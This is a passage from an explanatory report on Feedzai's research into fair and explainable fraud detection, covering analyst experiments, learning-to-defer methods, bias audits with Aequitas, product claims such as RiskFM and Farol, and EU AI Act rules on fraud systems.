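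The analysts worked first with data only, then with the score, and then with the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos, so practice could account for some of the speed they gained with the score. Practice doesn't explain why they slowed down again when the explanations appeared, but unfamiliarity with the new display might. Some analysts also checked the explanations more thoroughly than they might have with live transactions.

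### Why the conclusions changed

In the first experiment, the score appeared to reduce analysts' accuracy and explanations appeared to restore it. In the second, the score improved accuracy and explanations did not improve it further. The fraud rate probably explains part of the reversal. When shown the score, analysts in the first experiment judged 77% of transactions legitimate, though only half were. Judging most transactions legitimate works well in a review band with 15% fraud, but it guarantees many mistakes when half the sample is fraudulent.

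With the first experiment's error rates, a sample with 15% fraud would give accuracies of about 77% for data alone, 72% for the score and 78% to 80% for the explanations. Data alone would no longer be the most accurate option, but the score would still come last, so the fraud rate can't fully explain the results.

The first experiment was also small. The second changed several things at once, including the sample size and the option to escalate, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The second is the better guide to the retailer's work because its fraud rate, choices and costs are more realistic. But both experiments used the same three analysts, the only ones the retailer had for this job.

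### Eight versions of the same explanation

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026) had more participants and covered only Shapley values. These come in several versions because the model still needs a value for any hidden feature. That value can be zero, the average, one from a randomly chosen past case, or one from a case similar to the one under review, and each choice gives different Shapley values for the same score.

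The researchers compared eight versions across five datasets: four public datasets on health, credit and income, and a Feedzai dataset on card fraud. They trained a neural network to produce each version quickly, so that differences in speed or calculation error would not distort the comparison. Participants saw the score, a bar chart of the four most important features and short written reasons. They judged whether each case was risky and rated their confidence. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison, and the order was random, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier experiments.

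The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, of whom only five (13.5%) were professional fraud analysts. The main results combine all participants and all five datasets, so they mostly show how people with some technical knowledge use risk scores rather than how professional analysts review fraud cases.

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The researchers report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct decision with and without the explanation, so 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed significantly from 1. The uncertainty is wide. For the version with the highest ratio, the data are consistent with ratios from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

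Three versions did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is worrying, but it is indirect evidence of this bias, which also requires people to follow the model more often when it is wrong.

The study also tested measures that researchers commonly use to judge explanations without asking people. One is how quickly the model's certainty returns as the most important features are put back. Another is sparsity, the degree to which a few features account for most of the explanation, on the theory that short explanations are easier to understand. None of the measures predicted greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version that scored best on these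 two measures was among those that participants found most confusing. A bank that chose explanations this way could easily pick one that its analysts don't understand.

### Learning to defer

Explanations have not made analysts more accurate, so another approach is to change which cases they get. Ordinary review systems assign cases at random. In learning to defer, the system assigns each case to the model or to a particular analyst, depending on which it estimates is most likely to decide the case correctly.

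Earlier methods usually needed every analyst's decision on every training case, ignored workloads and treated all errors as equally costly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a method called DeCCaF that deals with all three problems:

1. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates each analyst's chance of deciding that case correctly. It learns from past reviews and needs only one analyst's decision per case.
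3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, choosing the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions that keeps to everyone's workload.

Assigning a batch of cases together, rather than one at a time, matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana and Rui each have time for one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, while Rui has 90% and 60%. Giving case 1 to Ana because she is better at it leaves Rui with case 2, for an average of 77.5%. Swapping the cases raises the average to 90%.

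The method gives the more serious kind of mistake more weight in training. In the main setting, a missed fraud counts as much as about 17.5 wrongful rejections, a ratio derived from the 5% cap on the false positive rate.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on the synthetic BAF applications. They combined two alert rates with three cost ratios to make six scenarios, and ran 25 variations of each. The table gives the error cost per 100 cases at the main cost ratio, counting a missed fraud as 1.

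| Who decides | Lower alert rate | Higher alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF cut costs by 8.4% on average and was significantly better than the earlier deferral method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongful rejections had the lowest cost and there were the fewest alerts, it did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the second model ranked the analysts' likelihood of being right less accurately than random guessing would, so DeCCaF had little useful information for assigning cases.

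### How the simulation works

Simulated analysts are common in this field because few public datasets contain several people's decisions on the same cases. To simulate an analyst, Alves and colleagues start with the correct answer for each application and flip it with a probability that depends on the applicant's features and the model's score. The weights differ for each analyst, so one might often miss fraud among high-income applicants, for example, while another relies heavily on the score.

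*FiFAR* (2023) is a public dataset of decisions by 50 simulated analysts with varied biases, along with workload limits. The researchers used it to compare assignment methods in 300 test scenarios. In 2025, the group published OpenL2D, the framework for generating such analysts, in *Scientific Data*. Other researchers can use the framework to set the biases and workloads themselves.

### Cases unlike the training data

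A deferral system can go wrong when new cases stop resembling old ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), an earlier critique from the group, points out that learning to defer does not account for fraudsters' reactions or changes in analysts' behavior.

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should switch strategy when cases are unfamiliar, and reports that its two methods beat existing ones in fraud detection. The lead author's earlier thesis, which has the same main title, describes two such methods in detail and gives figures for them.

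The first method in Pearson's thesis (2024) lowers the model's confidence as a case becomes less like the training data and moves its estimate for each analyst towards that person's average record. The second method sends any application that resembles neither past frauds nor past legitimate applications straight to a human, and uses ordinary learning to defer for the rest.

Pearson tested both methods by adding random noise to 20% of the applications, with five simulated analysts handling 40% of the cases. Under heavy noise, the error cost per 100 cases was 4.83 for the second method, 5.48 for the first and 5.89 for ordinary learning to defer. When the noise affected only numerical features, the results were nearly equal, at 5.06 for the second method, 4.93 for the first and 5.07 for ordinary learning to defer. The second method's 18% advantage over ordinary learning to defer therefore depends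 on cases being very unfamiliar.

The simulation also probably overstates the performance of methods that send unusual cases to people. A simulated analyst starts from the correct answer, so scrambling an application can at most change the chance of a mistake, whereas a real analyst would have to work from the scrambled application. Random noise is also a poor model of fraud, because fraudsters change their applications to look normal.

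### What simulated analysts can and can't establish

Simulation is good for comparing assignment methods because researchers know exactly how each simulated analyst behaves, can give every method the same cases and can repeat the test under hundreds of conditions. DeCCaF's results are good evidence that it uses limited analyst capacity better than the earlier method, provided that analysts' mistakes follow learnable patterns.

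Simulation can't show that real analysts' mistakes follow such patterns. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 decisions for each simulated analyst, whereas the Carnegie Mellon follow-up collected 3,500 in total from three people. A bank's records could supply enough decisions, but these might be much harder to predict than ones generated by a formula.

Real analysts also vary in ways that simulated ones don't. In the two retailer experiments, the same three people worked differently depending on what the screen showed. Analysts get tired as well, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises current deferral systems for treating a person as equally reliable throughout a session.

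The assignments could change how analysts work and how their managers judge them. Alves and colleagues warn that a system might keep giving the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than a less skilled colleague's. They suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and supply fresh data for retraining the system.

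## What is known about use in banks

Fairness research can reach a bank most directly through model selection, since data scientists could use Fairband or FairGBM when they choose a model for a client. A bank's own team can also download the department's open-source packages.

In its *Ethical AI Policy*, which applies to all its staff, Feedzai promises that its product can measure a model's bias and train less biased models. It also promises bias audits during testing, so that its data scientists can follow clients' governance rules. This seems to leave each bank to decide how large a gap between groups it will accept. The policy sets no minimum fairness ratio and doesn't require clients to use the fairness features.

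### What a bias audit reports

In its policy, Feedzai names Aequitas, the toolkit Saleiro helped build in Chicago, as the tool for these audits. For each past case, Aequitas needs the model's score or decision, the true outcome and the person's group. It doesn't need the model, so a bank could audit a Feedzai model without seeing how it works.

As Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) explain in *Aequitas*, the report gives several rates for each group, including:

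- the false positive rate
- the false negative rate, which is the share of fraud cases the model misses
- the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who are legitimate
- the false omission rate, which is the share of people the model lets through who are fraudsters.

The toolkit then divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. The user can choose the largest group, the group with the lowest rate or a historically favoured one. The user also sets a tolerance, τ, and a group passes if:

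τ ≤ group's rate / reference group's rate ≤ 1/τ

The common "80% rule" sets τ at 0.8, so the result must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. If a bank wrongly rejects 9% of older applicants and 4% of younger ones, the result is 2.25 and the model fails. With two groups, a model passes this test on false positive rates if its fairness ratio is at least 80%. FairGBM's average of 87.5% on the account-opening data would pass, but the 74.2% from Fairband's automatic setting would fail.

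Saleiro and colleagues recommend that data scientists audit candidate models before choosing one, and that the client run its own audit before accepting the model and again at intervals, because a model can become less fair over time. In 2018 they found that such audits were not standard practice, mainly because developers and decision-makers didn't work together closely enough.

An audit alone can't close the gaps it finds. *Aequitas Flow*, by Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) from Feedzai, the University of Porto and Carnegie Mellon, adds tools for training fairer models. The user chooses datasets and methods, and the software tunes the models, audits them and plots fairness against performance. It came with 15 methods, including FairGBM, and 11 datasets, including the BAF suite.

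Aequitas Flow also includes post-processing methods, so a bank could use it to compare post-processing with FairGBM on the bank's own applications. The published fraud tests don't include this comparison.

### Downloads and patents

In November 2026 Feedzai counted more than a million downloads of its ten open-source packages. It doesn't give a figure for each package, and some have nothing to do with fairness, such as one that makes data visualizations accessible to people with disabilities. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since the same team may install a package many times.

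They are an especially poor guide to banks' use of FairGBM, because its open-source licence covers only non-commercial use. For commercial use, a bank has to contact Feedzai. In the code's documentation, Cruz and colleagues call FairGBM a research project and warn that its default settings are less robust than those of ordinary LightGBM.

The patent count is less clear. The department's home page lists both "100+ patents" and "100 Filed Patents", and a filing is only an application. Feedzai's *The 100-Patent Milestone* (2026) marks the company's 100th patent, but Pedro Barata, its chief product officer, refers to around 100 patents and patent applications in the Pulse 2.0 interview *Feedzai*. The number granted is therefore probably well below 100. In May 2024, Feedzai listed 15 patent numbers as granted and more than 30 patents as pending, but said the list might be incomplete.

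Three of those 15 are relevant to FATE. One covers generating a dataset with a chosen bias to test a model's fairness, as the BAF researchers did, and the other two cover explanations. None of the titles mentions training or selecting fairer models.

A patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. In the interview about the 100th patent, Bizarro says that some of the department's research never leads to a product. He gives Railgun, the engine that processes clients' transactions, as an example of research that did.

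### Feedzai's claims about its products

Feedzai announced Fairband in March 2021. According to *Feedzai announces advanced framework for AI fairness* (2021), The Paypers' summary of the press release, Fairband increased fairness "by up to 93%, on average" at no extra training cost. The figure is hard to interpret because it is presented as both a maximum and an average. The summary leaves out the fairness measure, the dataset and any loss of recall, although Fairband's models caught about four percentage points less fraud in the main account-opening test.

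When Feedzai released FairGBM, it said the method was "available in our products". In a follow-up interview that Feedzai published, Catarina Belém, one of the method's developers, said it was rewarding to see the work "reaching production, getting deployed". This is the company's clearest public claim of real use, but Belém doesn't name a bank or give any results.

In November 2025, Feedzai (2025) still described its focus as incorporating the TRUST principles into every product. Feedzai's *Press Releases* lists 15 headlines from March 2025 to February 2026, including one about the analyst simulator OpenL2D. None is about a bank adopting a fairness feature.

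In this material, Feedzai doesn't name any bank that uses Fairband or FairGBM, give fairness figures from a live system before and after a change, or identify an outside auditor who has checked its models for bias. It promises "regular audits and assessments" in its policy but doesn't say who carries them out. The certifications it lists, such as ISO/IEC 27001, are for information security.

Banks may be using these methods without disclosing it. They have good reason to keep quiet about their fraud controls, and a bank that published a large gap between groups could face complaints. But without published results from live use, outsiders cannot tell whether the research has reduced wrongful rejections.

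In *How fragmented banking systems became fraud's best weapon, with Feedzai’s Pedro Bizarro*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Banking Reinvented, Bizarro argued that companies building AI should treat fairness as an engineering decision at the start of a project rather than a compliance check at the end. He is right that a team should plan early, since it has to collect data on which groups people belong to. But a team with that data can also correct a finished model by setting a separate cutoff for each group, which worked well in Cruz and Hardt's tests on census and survey data.

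### Whether the results apply to payments

The fraud tests of Fairband and FairGBM used account applications, but much of Feedzai's business is scoring payments. The most relevant evidence on payments comes from *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024). Five of its seven authors worked at Featurespace, a British fraud-detection company that competes with Feedzai and funded the study. The paper describes itself as the first bias audit of transaction-fraud models.

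The researchers trained LightGBM models on two synthetic sets of card transactions and compared the results for men and women. False positive rates for payments can be so low that the difference between two groups looks negligible even when one rate is double the other. They therefore divided the difference by the higher rate:

normalised gap = (higher FPR − lower FPR) / higher FPR

The gap equals 1 minus the fairness ratio. Any gap above 0.05, meaning a fairness ratio below 95%, was treated as significant. This threshold is much stricter than the 80% rule, and it isn't a test of statistical significance.

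The researchers first used a single cutoff for everyone, which produced five false alarms for every fraud caught. The models caught about the same share of fraud against men and women, but the false positive rates differed by more than the 5% limit. Removing gender from the data didn't help, probably because other features were correlated with it.

The researchers then gave men and women separate cutoffs, so that both groups had the same number of false alarms per fraud caught. At stricter cutoffs, with few false alarms, the models caught a noticeably larger share of fraud for one gender than the other. A bank that equalises one kind of error could therefore leave some customers less protected against fraud.

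The audit gives some reason to expect unfairness in payments too, although its data were synthetic and it covered only gender. It doesn't show whether FairGBM would help, because the only remedy tested was removing gender.

Payments also raise problems that account applications don't. A person applies once but may make hundreds of payments a year. Suppose two customers each make 200 legitimate payments, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of payments like the first customer's and 0.2% of payments like the second's. If the errors are independent, the first customer has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful flag and the second has a 33% chance. Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend measuring fairness per cardholder as well as per transaction, and giving more weight to blocked purchases of essential goods than to blocked purchases of luxuries.

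The organisation scoring a payment may not know the customer's age, gender or ethnicity, and several people may share an account. FairGBM needs this demographic data for training, so it could be harder to use for payments than for account applications, even if it worked equally well for both.

### RiskFM, Farol and the digital euro

In March 2026, Feedzai (2026) announced RiskFM, a foundation model for financial data. Feedzai trains one model on data from many institutions instead of building a separate model for each client. The data include account openings, payments and money-laundering checks. The company says RiskFM matches custom-built models when trained on data from only one client and beats them when trained on data from several.

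The announcement includes no numerical results for this, and no results on fairness or explanations. It quotes a Lloyds Banking Group executive, who says the bank has worked with Feedzai on AI for years and calls RiskFM "an exciting milestone". The executive doesn't mention fairness or say that the bank uses RiskFM. Feedzai was still testing the model with early adopters.

The earlier fairness results may not carry over to RiskFM. FairGBM applies only to gradient-boosted trees, and Feedzai presents RiskFM as an alternative to them. Separate cutoffs would still be possible, since they require only the scores. If many banks come to rely on RiskFM, any bias in it could affect customers at all of them.

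Feedzai (2026) announced Farol, an AI agent for fraud analysts, in September 2026. It summarises alerts, drafts reports of suspicious activity and answers questions about the software. It also looks for fraud rules that cause many false alarms without catching fraud, and suggests better thresholds. Feedzai says Farol cuts the time spent on each alert by 20% and drafts reports up to 12 times faster (IT Finanzmagazin, *KI-Agent Farol greift Bank-IT-Teams bei der Betrugsbekämpfung unter die Arme*, 2026).

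The article mentions audit trails, which let a bank trace what the agent did, but reports no results on fairness or on whether analysts make better decisions. Summaries could make analysts faster or more confident without making them more accurate, as happened in some of the group's experiments. A bank that changes a threshold on Farol's advice would also need to check its error rates again, because the change affects who gets flagged.

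Feedzai says it assesses $9 trillion in payments a year and protects more than a billion consumers.

The digital euro could extend Feedzai's reach. In October 2025 the ECB (2025) ranked Feedzai first and Capgemini second for the currency's risk and fraud management, so requests for work will go to Feedzai first. Feedzai (2025) gives the agreement's estimated value as €79.1 million and its maximum as €237.3 million. American Banker's *Europe's central bank taps Feedzai for digital euro fraud shield* reports that Feedzai will supply fraud statistics to banks and other payment providers.

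None of this money is guaranteed. The agreement involved no payment at that stage, and the ECB said it would decide whether to issue a digital euro only after the EU adopted the necessary law.

### The fraud exception in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives banks little reason to use fairness methods in fraud detection. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud, as the trade body Leaseurope explains. High-risk systems have to meet extra requirements, including checks for bias in their data, but a system used only to detect fraud in account applications probably doesn't have to meet them.

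In June 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the European Commission, in draft guidance, limits the exception to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. The exception doesn't cover money-laundering checks, though these often fall outside the credit-scoring category anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness.

The boundary could matter for accounts like those in Feedzai's dataset, which came with a line of credit. If a bank used the same system mainly to decide whether an honest applicant could repay, the exception probably wouldn't apply.

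The high-risk requirements are not yet in force, even for credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, amended the AI Act and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), moved the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then will generally have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

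The amendment makes some bias audits easier, though it doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias. Digital Policy Alert notes that this permission now extends to other providers and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. They must show that the processing is strictly necessary and first consider using less sensitive or synthetic data.

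Banks still have duties under EU data-protection law. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, confirms that this law continues to apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires fair processing of personal data and restricts significant decisions made without human involvement, which could include automatically refusing someone an account.

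Kamalaruban and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and SR 11-7, US regulators' guidance on managing model risk. They can give a bank reason to check its fraud models for bias, but neither sets a minimum fairness ratio.
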